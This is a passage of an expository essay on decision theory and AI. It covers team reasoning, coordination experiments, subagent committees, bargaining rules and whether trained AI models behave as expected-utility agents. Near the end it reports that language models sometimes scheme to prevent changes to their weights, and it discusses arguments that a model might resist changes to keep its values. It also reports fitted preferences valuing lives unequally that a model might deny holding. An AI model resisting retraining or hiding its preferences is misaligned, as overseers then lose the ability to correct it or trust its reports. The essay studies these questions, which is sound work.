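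Caring about each other doesn't help. If Jack and Sue each want to maximise the sum of their payoffs, meeting at the pub is worth 4 to each of them and meeting at the car park is worth 2. Jack should then choose the pub if 4*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which again means *p* must be above one third.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players reject any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. This principle gives the right answer, but Bardsley and Ule object in *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) that it is arbitrary because it doesn't explain why either player should expect the other to follow it.

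### What should we do?

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed a different answer, which they call team reasoning. The philosopher Natalie Gold has worked on it too, partly with Sugden. A player who reasons this way asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" Jack compares the four combinations of choices in the table, sees that the best one is for both to go to the pub, and does his part by going. If Sue reasons the same way, they will meet.

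Jack's payoffs are the same as before, but the unit of agency has changed because he is now choosing for the pair. Anderson's residents do something similar in a drought when they ask what all of them could do about their gardens.

The theory therefore keeps utility maximisation but applies it to a team. The team needs its own utility function, and Bacharach assumes that this function treats the players alike and rises whenever either of them gains. As with Harsanyi's weights, this requires a common scale for their payoffs. It also doesn't help a couple like Anna and Ben when each wants only what the other wants, since neither has a payoff of their own to include in the team's utility.

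Gold and Sugden argue that team reasoning also makes an intention shared. On their view, the business school graduates lack a shared intention because each asked only what he himself should do. This explains Searle's example without a special kind of intention. But team reasoning can't be necessary for acting together in general. Legislators from rival parties sometimes pass a law together even though each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable, and they may never have asked what would be best for all of them.

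### When the other player may not be on the team

Team reasoning can also lead people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Jack and Sue get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. Each gains by defecting, but the pair does best if both cooperate.

Jack may doubt whether Sue is thinking as a member of the team, though. Bacharach considered cases in which each player reasons as a team member with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise defects. Suppose that the plan is for team members to cooperate. Both players then cooperate with probability *w*², and they get 3 each. Just one cooperates with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), which gives them 1.5 each on average. Both defect with probability (1 − *w*)² and get 2 each. Before anyone knows how they will reason, the average payoff is

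3*w*² + 3*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 2*w*² − *w* + 2.

The cooperative plan is better than universal defection, which gives each player 2, when *w* is above one half. The plan gives each player 2.72 on average when *w* is 0.9, but only 1.875 when *w* is 0.25, so in that case a team member should defect for the good of the team.

The plan can be good for the team but bad for the people who carry it out. A player who cooperates gets 3 with probability *w* and −1 otherwise. That averages 4*w* − 1, which is above 2 only when *w* is above three quarters. When *w* is 0.6, a cooperator gets 1.4 on average and a defector gets 3.2. The average across all players is 2.12, which is still above 2, so on Bacharach's theory a team member should cooperate. Sugden is less demanding, because he thinks people have reason to do their part only if they have some assurance that the others will do theirs.

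This case shows another difference between team reasoning and altruism. Suppose Sue wants to maximise the sum of the payoffs and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Jack will cooperate. The expected sum is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 if she cooperates and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 if she defects, so she cooperates. But if both cooperate 40 per cent of the time, they average only 1.92 each, which is less than they would get by always defecting. An altruist takes the other player's behaviour as given and so may keep a bad arrangement going, whereas a team reasoner compares whole arrangements and would choose mutual defection over this one.

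### Experiments

People almost always choose the better option in Hi-Lo games with two options, but this isn't enough to show that they use team reasoning. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random players, and more sophisticated players respond to a mixture of both types. If Sue were equally likely to go to either place, the pub would be worth 1 to Jack and the car park 0.5, so this theory also predicts that he will go to the pub.

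Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments to find out which explanation is right. In a typical Hi-Lo game, two players choose among five options and win money only if they pick the same one. Four options pay 10 and the fifth pays 9. Someone who expects the other player to choose at random should choose a 10. But if nothing distinguishes the four 10s, two players who each pick one will match only a quarter of the time and average 2.5. Team reasoners should therefore choose the 9.

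One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, while players in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often, a pattern neither theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other games in the same sessions caused this difference. Players in Amsterdam could solve some of those games by looking for the odd one out, which may have led them to notice that there was only one 9. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) gives more detail about games like this one.

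Bardsley and Ule used a game that separates the two theories more clearly. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger number. Against a partner who picks at random, the best choice is 2 or 3, which loses 5.2 on average, whereas 10 loses 8. But the pair does best if both choose 10.

In an experiment in Amsterdam, 44 people each played once with a partner who chose freely and once with a partner whose number a computer picked at random. With the free partner, 28 chose 10 and only three chose 2 or 3. With the random partner, six chose 10. So most people weren't treating a human partner as random. They also responded badly to the random partner, most often choosing 1, which is never the best choice in that case.

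Since people might simply like the number 10, Bardsley and Ule ran another experiment with three games in which the best number for the pair was 7, 8 or 5. Players had to do some arithmetic to find it. In the first game, matching on a prime number paid that number and matching on any other number paid half of it. Each person played first with a partner who chose freely, and then with one for whom a computer chose the pair's best number.

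| Best number for the pair | Players | Chose it with a free partner | Chose it when the computer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 15 |

Only 44 of the 90 players chose the best number when they knew that their partner's number would match their own. The others had probably not worked out which number was best. Just as many chose it when their partner could choose freely, so team reasoning may have been about as common as it could be, given how many players could work out the best number. Some players also seemed cautious, since 26 of the 35 who changed their number between the two rounds chose a lower one when their partner could choose freely.

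These results are better evidence against the rival theory than for team reasoning. When 64 per cent of players choose 10, a selfish player who foresees this should choose it too, because she will win 2.8 on average and would lose money with any other number. The experiment can't show whether she asked what "we" should do or just guessed correctly what other people would do. Team reasoning does explain why so many people would choose 10, whereas the explanation based on correct guesses assumes that they will.

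Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, compared team reasoning with several rivals, including cognitive hierarchy theory, in more complicated games. Faillo and colleagues see some evidence of team reasoning in the results, but many players seem to have chosen at random or as if they expected their partner to. They suggest the games may have been too difficult.

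In their own experiment, Faillo and colleagues used games with three options, two of which were equivalent, so players could reliably match only by choosing the third. People were more likely to choose the third option if it paid the two players more equally than the others did, and less likely if either of the other options would have paid both players more. Suppose that two options pay each player 10 and the third pays each player 9. The third is the team's best choice, but to recognize this, players have to give up on a 10 that they would both prefer. Faillo and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain how people coordinate.

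### When do people think as a team?

The main objection to the theory of team reasoning is that it doesn't predict when people will reason as a team. Unless we can estimate *w* before Jack chooses, the theory fits whatever he does, because we can say afterwards that he was thinking as a member of the team if he cooperated and that he wasn't if he defected.

Several researchers have tried to specify when people think as a team. Bacharach suggested that people identify with a group when they can see that they might end up in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome. Alessandra Smerilli's condition is that nobody has an incentive to depart from what is best for the team. Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo proposed that the players' payoffs must tend to rise and fall together. Hi-Lo meets all three conditions, so we can't use it to decide which is right. The prisoner's dilemma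 above meets only Bacharach's. It fails Smerilli's because each player gains by defecting, and Tan and Zizzo's because the correlation between the players' payoffs across the four outcomes is about −0.8. If people readily think as a team in games like that one, Smerilli's condition and Tan and Zizzo's are too strict.

Bardsley and Ule propose that people identify with each other when they share the same fate, as the players in their games do by always winning or losing the same amount. This could explain a result that is awkward for the theory of team reasoning. Vincent Crawford and colleagues gave pairs of players two options, one with a label that made it stand out. The players coordinated well when both options paid them equally, but even a small conflict over which option was better reduced their success to the level of chance. Team reasoners should have ignored the conflict and used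 the label, but perhaps the conflict stopped the players from seeing themselves as a team.

Sugden thinks a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it, and people can decline to do so. In his view, then, the structure of a game need not settle whether the players form a team. This makes team reasoning harder to test, but it fits the way Jack and Sue might behave after the walk. Sue has good reason to wonder whether Jack still thinks of them as "we", and she can't find out from the payoffs.

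Economists usually assume that people reason as individuals, and they seldom think this assumption needs evidence. It leaves them unable to recommend the option that almost everyone chooses in the game Hi-Lo.

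## Agents made of subagents

The mother with the job offer cannot rank the job against staying, so no single utility function represents her preferences. Two functions together could represent them, for example one that scores her options from her standpoint as an engineer and another that scores them from her standpoint as a mother.

| | As an engineer | As a mother |
|---|---|---|
| Job at $60,000 | 10 | 4 |
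| Job at $59,000 | 9 | 3 |
| Staying | 5 | 8 |

Suppose she prefers one option to another only when both columns give it a higher score. She then prefers the better-paid job to the worse-paid one, and has no preference between either job and staying. The rule works for lotteries too. A coin toss between the job at $60,000 and staying has an expected utility of 7.5 in the first column and 6 in the second, so she prefers it to a part-time post that scores 7 and 5.

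Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom in 1962 and showed that one utility function can still agree with every preference an agent has. But the function also ranks options the agent doesn't rank. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions avoids this. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set exists for which one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the case in which the set needs only one function.

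*Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) suggests how an agent might come to need several utility functions. A person may consider more than one a reasonable basis for a decision, and reach no verdict when they conflict. But the theorem doesn't prove that the mother has an engineer and a mother inside her. If we added a third column with the average of the other two, it would agree with them whenever they agree with each other. Her preferences would stay the same, so we can't infer from them whether she has two standpoints or three.

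### A committee with vetoes

A subagent is a part of an agent that we can describe as having beliefs or goals of its own. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that we should think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with an ordinary utility function and a veto over any change. The mother's committee would refuse to trade the $60,000 job for her present post because the engineer would object, so the two-trade money pump could not begin. The dean's three trades with the professor would also fail against such a committee, because it accepts only trades that leave no member worse off.

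Wentworth pointed out that if there are finitely many options, a large enough committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. He had financial markets in mind. Each trader has a veto over what happens to their own goods, and nobody can get free money from an efficient market. But what the market buys next depends on which traders have grown rich, so its preferences will seem to depend on its history to an observer who sees only prices and total holdings.

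He also guessed that people behave more like committees of this kind than like single maximisers. The guess is plausible when people feel torn, but a divided mind need not work by unanimity. Someone who eats a third slice of cake while telling herself to stop has overruled one of her subagents. A veto protects what the agent already has, so it gives no guidance when there is nothing to keep. If the mother's employer closed and she had to choose between two new jobs, one better paid and one nearer the school, her committee would have no way to choose.

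### Why the members might sign a contract

Wentworth later decided that such committees would not last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members can do better by making a contract, and that the contract turns them into a single expected-utility agent. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
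| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With their vetoes, they refuse every offer, and their scores average 2 for Lorell and 1.5 for Wentworth. If each gives up that veto, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

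The bargain is less attractive to Lorell if the second kind of evening is more common. If it makes up three quarters of the total, giving up both vetoes lowers his average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to draw lots when they sign. Lorell gives up his veto with a probability of one third and otherwise keeps it for good. They can then expect to eat anchovy as often as before, with pepperoni in place of mushroom on a quarter of the evenings, and each gains 0.25. (If Lorell keeps his veto, the pair still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but both come above mushroom, and a utility function that treats them as a tie fits what the pair does.)

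The same argument applies whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. Its members can then gain from a contract like this. When no such trio of options remains, the committee's preferences already fit a utility function. Most economists deny that a real market behaves like one maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if the economists are right, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

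Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses themselves. The two subagents have to agree about which offers are likely, or no pair of probabilities may suit both. They also have to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley's reply to *Why Not Subagents?* concentrates on this last requirement and objects that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences. A committee that can see which offers are coming can plan ahead, as the mother could, and keep its incomplete preferences. A committee that can't see them doesn't know it is missing anything, so it has no reason to sign.

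Thornley's objection does not rule out the case in which somebody with foresight designs agents that have none. Evolution or the training of an AI system might have the same effect. The objection also leaves the two sides closer than they seem. As in a merger, when lotteries are available, a plan that no other plan beats for every member maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so an observer could always fit a utility function to it afterwards. But the committee has no set of weights that it held all along and would use again next time.

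### Multiplying instead of adding

*On The Independence Axiom* describes independence as the axiom that does an enormous amount of the structural work in expected-utility theory, and the other three as fairly uncontroversial. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, rejects it. He imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which would be far better for him than either. We can add numbers:

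| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 |
| Boston | 3 | 8 |
| California | 3 | 20 |

Garrabrant has the couple choose by John Nash's bargaining rule. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, they maximise the product of their expected utilities, if failing to agree would be worth 0 to each of them. Atlanta scores 5 × 2 = 10 and Boston scores 3 × 8 = 24, so if those are the only options, they go to Boston.

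Suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting the job, and they will go to California if he gets it. "California, or else Atlanta" gives Alice 3.4 and Bob 16.4, for a product of 55.8. "California, or else Boston" gives them 3 and 17.6, for a product of 52.8. They therefore plan to go to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. Independence requires them to ignore California, since it is equally likely under both plans. But they take it into account, because it makes Bob's prospects so good that it seems fair to let Alice have her way if he doesn't get the job.

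The couple average each person's utility over the outcomes, then multiply the two averages. If they instead multiplied Alice's and Bob's utilities for each city and then averaged the products, they would be maximising an ordinary expected utility and would choose Boston in both situations.

Nash's rule also has an advantage over Harsanyi's weighted sum, because it doesn't need a common scale for the two people's utilities. If we doubled all Bob's utilities, every product would double and the couple would make the same choice. The rule favors tossing a coin for an indivisible cake over giving it to either person outright, because the toss gives a product of ½ × ½, or 0.25, while giving the cake to one person gives 0.

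Garrabrant argues that a stranger could not exploit the couple by offering to let them switch to Boston for a penny when the job has fallen through and they are packing for Atlanta. They would gladly have paid the penny if California had never come up, but now they would refuse, because they are keeping to a plan that took Bob's chance of California into account.

One critic answered that in the actual world Bob got nothing from that chance and still wants to live in Boston. The critic also thought the couple should go to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, which might suit both of them better. Garrabrant had assumed that they couldn't easily make up for such a large sacrifice. They mainly disagree about whether a chance that came to nothing should count as a benefit to Bob. People who care about fair lotteries will probably side with Garrabrant, at least when the lottery is for a cake.

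Another critic thought it confusing to call this a preference, because Alice and Bob have preferences while the couple only has a procedure for reaching decisions. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if a couple can't. He thinks a single person can reasonably treat her different wants the way Alice and Bob treat each other. If so, the mother might take a job far from her son's school because an earlier decision had given his needs such a good chance of being met, and an observer who looked only at the present choice would misread her.

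### Giving weight to whoever predicts better

Nash's rule, as Garrabrant uses it, lets a couple agree about how likely California is. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what a machine should do for two owners who disagree about the facts. He hopes that an answer would make it easier for rival countries to share one AI system instead of racing to build two. He looks for policies that no change could make better for one owner without making them worse for the other. A machine following such a policy has to evaluate each action for each owner using that owner's own beliefs, and over time give more priority to the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

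Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, they get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before the cake arrives, both would agree to the second plan.

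A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities can't give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it isn't. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour, since splitting gives a total utility of 20 + 20, which is more than the 30 from giving one person the whole cake. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least two thirds, and then it never gives Bob the whole cake. To follow the policy, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

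These shifts compound. If Alice assigns a probability of 60 per cent to what happens each day for ten days, and Bob assigns 40 per cent, her weight ends up about 58 times his, although neither was ever badly wrong. Bob agreed to this because he expected his own weight to grow, and by the tenth day he will want to cancel the agreement.

The result depends on the strong assumption, which Critch calls critical, that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and see no reason to change their own mind. Two people who respected each other's judgement would probably revise their beliefs toward each other's when they learned that they disagreed so sharply, and the bet would then be much less appealing. Mongin's worry about people who agree for incompatible reasons applies here too. Critch's policy is best suited to parties who would otherwise walk away, since it offers them a deal that each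 considers good.

Critch's robot breaks with expected utility only from one point of view. He and Russell prove that a policy is optimal in their sense if and only if it would be the best policy for a single agent in an artificial situation. In that situation, a weighted coin has decided whether the world works as Alice thinks and only her utilities count, or it works as Bob thinks and only his count. An agent that didn't know how the coin had landed would update its beliefs in the ordinary way, and its actions would match the robot's shifting priorities exactly. So an expected-utility agent can do everything the robot does, as long as its outcomes include whose view of the world was right.

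### Markets, auctions and votes

Richard Ngo wants a theory in which agents consist of subagents that both cooperate and compete. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo 2024) begins with a person's goals. In its example, a medieval believer wants above all to get his soul into heaven, then learns that there are no souls. He could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torment while he is alive. Ngo suggests treating the goal as a subagent that has an interest in its own survival and bargains with the believer's wish for a tidier set of goals. Ngo admits that crediting goals with that much awareness is speculative.

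Ngo also points out that no court will enforce Wentworth and Lorell's contract when the parties to it are subagents within one person. He tentatively answers that someone who breaks her past self's commitments can't expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now, so an agent has something to gain from a general habit of keeping them.

In later work he assigns a different mechanism to each part of the agent's thinking, so that no subagent gains by misrepresenting itself:

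- Prediction markets settle what the agent believes. A subagent that thinks rain more likely than the current price implies can buy shares that pay out if it rains, and loses by betting on anything it doesn't believe.
- Auctions settle what the agent does. A plan is useful only if one subagent controls all of its steps, so subagents bid for control and receive whatever reward follows. None of them should bid more than the reward it really expects.
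- Votes settle what the agent values. Here no later event shows who was right, so there is nothing to bet on. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Ngo expects the random ballot to encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents have one vote each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each averages 5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 7. But if one votes for its favourite while the other votes for the compromise, the first averages 8.5 and the second 3.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both gain from agreeing to compromise, but the ballot doesn't stop either from breaking the agreement. Ngo admits the related weakness that subagents may start from extreme positions to win concessions.

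If the scheme works, we can say what the whole agent believes (its market prices) and what it wants (the result of its votes), even though no single subagent has those beliefs or wants. Ngo calls the theory vague and has not proved that subagents would settle on these mechanisms. But his reasons for choosing them are good, because they address the assumption in Harsanyi's theorem that somebody knows the members' true utilities.

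### The same kind of thing at every level

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents, such as states, firms and perhaps minds. He thinks existing theories go wrong by treating the result of combining agents as a decision, as in a vote, rather than as another agent. He sets three requirements for the new theory. The whole and its parts must be the same type of object. The theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency by reducing that of its members. And the objects must represent something like beliefs and goals. He compares the present state of the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it.

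Harsanyi's theorem meets the first requirement, since it builds an expected-utility agent out of expected-utility agents. It does badly on the second, because a weighted sum shows what the group decides but not which members were overruled. Sets of utility functions do better. If each member of a committee is itself a committee with vetoes, pooling all their utility functions into one larger set produces a committee of the same type and preserves every member's objections. But these sets can't represent beliefs that differ between levels, and Kulveit wants to describe a firm that has different beliefs about its market than its staff do and wants them to be more loyal.

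A reviewer of Kulveit's essay sketched a toy model of when a group has intentions of its own. In this model, we can ascribe an intention to a decision if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the one best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss.

Either player could have a reason to toss her coin instead of picking a face. Suppose she wants the faces to match, and believes that if she picks a face, the other player will pick the opposite one. She then expects never to get a match by picking, and to get one half the time by tossing. But no utility function makes tossing both coins the best choice for the pair. Tossing leads to each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so its expected utility is the average of their utilities. That average can't be higher than the utility of the best result, which the pair could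 have got for certain by picking the faces. So each player has an intention but the pair has none, although it would have had one if they had picked heads and tails outright.

The model captures a familiar situation in which each person acts for a reason but their combined action has no point. This result depends on expected utility. A pair that bargains in Garrabrant's way could have a reason to toss their coins if one wins when the faces match and the other wins when they differ. The product of their expected utilities is 0 for any two fixed faces and 0.25 if they toss. Tossing only one coin also gives 0.25, so tossing both still wouldn't be the single best choice. Whether a group looks like an agent can therefore depend on which theory of rational choice we apply to it.

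### When pooling benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet Kulveit's first requirement by treating every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. They borrow the idea from active inference, a neuroscience theory that an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. An outcome's utility for an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They choose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probability to real text.

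There are two standard ways to combine such agents. A linear pool averages their probabilities, and a logarithmic pool uses the geometric average that Dietrich favours. A member benefits if its expected log score is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution. Suppose two agents with equal weights are concerned with what is for dinner:

| | Curry | Pasta | Thai | Each agent's expected score |
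|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.375 |
| Second agent alone | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | −0.360 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so both agents lose from the linear pool and gain from the logarithmic one. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never help some members without hurting others. They compare it to choosing a member at random and letting that member decide. The member with the highest expected score on its own loses when another member decides. The outcomes then follow the deciding member's distribution, and no other distribution has a higher expected score on them. The first member can therefore expect to score no higher than the deciding member, whose score is no higher than the first member's would have been on its own.

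They also prove that logarithmic pooling can't help every member when there are only two outcomes. If one agent gives Thai food 0.9 and the other gives it 0.8, the pool gives it about 0.86, which is better for the second agent and worse for the first. With three or more outcomes, as in the table, every member can sometimes gain, but for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this.

The agents in the table "benefit" because their disagreements about curry and pasta partly cancel out, and the rescaling moves the spare probability to the dinner they both like best. A formula in the paper shows that an agent can gain only if the pool is more concentrated than the agent's own distribution. The gain equals the entropy of the agent's distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), minus the entropy of the pool, minus a penalty for how far the pool departs from the agent's distribution,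 which is never negative. For our two agents, this is 0.375 − 0.339 − 0.020, or about 0.016.

The logarithmic pool can also concentrate on an outcome that is neither agent's favourite, which looks much more like a compromise. Suppose two agents each give 11 per cent to a favourite of their own and 10 per cent to a second choice that they share. Each gives one chance in ten thousand to the other's favourite, one in ten thousand to the other's thousand minor outcomes together, and spreads the rest over a thousand minor outcomes of its own. The pool then gives the shared second choice about 80 per cent, and both agents' scores rise from −6.12 to −3.82.

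Even so, the first agent in the table doesn't need a partner to improve its score. If Thai food were certain, the agent would score −0.105, far better than the pool gives it. If its 0.90 is a belief about dinner, becoming more certain without new evidence is a mistake and not a benefit. If it is a goal, we need to know why the agent was content to get its favourite only nine times in ten. Lee and colleagues use one distribution for both beliefs and goals. Their theorems show when pooling sharpens every member's distribution in a direction that member likes, but not yet when separate agents have reason to join.

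The theorems also don't tell us which subagents an agent has. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any distribution into as many different subagents as we like. Because such a split is always possible, finding one doesn't by itself tell us anything new about the agent, and the same is true of utility functions over whole histories. They acknowledge this, and say that the components in their model need not match anything a researcher could identify inside a trained network. A merger can also benefit an agent while leaving one of its own subagents worse off, so applying the same theory at different levels can lead to different verdicts on the merger.

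### Where expected utility remains

Of these proposals, Garrabrant's departs furthest from the expected-utility agent. His couple can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, which no expected-utility agent does. The committee with vetoes gives up only completeness, and it reduces to the standard model when it has one member.

Wentworth and Lorell's contract and Critch's robot both make the group as a whole an expected-utility agent. The group's utility function only has to cover the pizzas under the contract, but with the robot it also has to cover whose predictions came true, which a single owner would have no reason to care about. Lee and colleagues also add up the members' utilities, as Harsanyi did, but their composite agent then samples an outcome, whereas Harsanyi's group would choose the best one.

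Proposals that reject the expected-utility model for a whole agent usually still apply it to the subagents. Alice and Bob each have an ordinary utility function, and so does every member of Wentworth's original committee. Ngo doesn't think a whole person or a large subagent is a maximiser, but he is willing to describe the smallest subagents as maximisers. A subagent that picks up a cup, for example, might assign a utility of 1 to having the cup in hand within the next second, 0 to not having it and −10 to knocking it over.

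## Is a trained AI model an expected-utility agent?

Developers train a language model to predict text and then to behave as they want, and any preferences it has come from that training rather than from a utility function they wrote. Several writers on AI safety have nevertheless predicted that a capable enough AI system will behave like an expected-utility agent, however it was built. Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The argument is that an agent that violates the axioms of expected-utility theory risks being money-pumped, which means accepting a series of trades that leaves it with less and gives it nothing in return. Developers and market competition will push AI systems towards competence, which includes avoiding such losses, so advanced systems will probably satisfy the axioms.

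Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this argument fails but that a weaker version of it survives.

### Why incoherence may persist

The argument needs a money pump for every axiom, and nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an AI system in a hospital refuses any risk of a patient's death, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of one in a billion, just as it would to remove a 10 per cent risk. This may be foolish, but the penny buys a lower risk of death, so the system doesn't suffer a certain loss.

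Even a flaw that does lead to guaranteed losses may not be worth removing. Many company boards decide by majority vote, so their preferences can form a cycle like the three friends' preferences about their holiday, and fierce competition hasn't ended the practice. Anyone who wants to exploit a cycle has to know about it and have access to what the victim would trade for. It is usually easier to cheat people by lying to them, threatening them or knowing more than they do, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect them from that.

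Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into teaching the system about the stock market, which might prevent larger losses. Exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable. Bales adds a less obvious drawback, which arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor could not have all three preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse, because it prefers C to A.

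The prediction is also uninformative by itself, since any behaviour fits some utility function. It becomes useful only when we can say what the system values. If a system values every game of chess it wins, at any time and without limit, we can expect it to seek computers, electricity and its own survival. It has much less reason to seek them if it values only winning its current game.

Bales concludes that training will probably make AI systems more coherent than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or in which people could easily exploit them. Researchers can still test this weaker prediction, because it implies that more capable models should be more coherent. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness.

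### Other things a mind could grow into

Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as an agent with a fixed utility function might. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, offers three possible explanations. Any sufficiently intelligent mind might do this. The models might be imitating human predictions about AI, in which case they would behave differently if people had written different predictions. Or they might be turning into something else that resembles an expected-utility agent only at close range, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat.

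Salamon similarly doubts that people are expected-utility agents. They sometimes calculate expected utilities, but they have often followed friends, roles and traditions even when this obviously worked against what they said they wanted. She guesses that there are several simple mathematical ideals of how to be a mind, and that a mind that models itself on one gets better at approximating it, at least for a while.

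Salamon's tentative example of an alternative is an economy. A farmer who fears a drought spends money preparing for it, which leaves him with less influence over what the economy produces if it rains. The chance of a drought therefore changes what the economy "wants" even when no drought comes. This violates the independence axiom, for a reason Salamon takes from Garrabrant, yet economies last and become more capable. She admits that she can't explain mathematically how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but she also can't explain how an expected-utility agent would keep its goals intact.

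The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that it helps to ask how much a mind cares about the future. A model trained to be helpful and honest probably also comes to prefer staying that way, which gives it some reason to resist changes. But it can care about its present conduct too, and Byrnes has seen no good argument that concern for the distant future would displace its other concerns as it became more intelligent. He still thinks that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have the most effect on it. Like Bales, he treats the content of an AI system's preferences as more important than their form.

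### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how coherent the preferences of 23 language models were. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times.

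They then fitted utilities to the answers. Since models don't always answer the same way, each outcome had an average utility and some random variation around it. If x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability that a model chooses x is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of one half, for example, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

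The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas random answers would do so in a quarter. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

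Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly.

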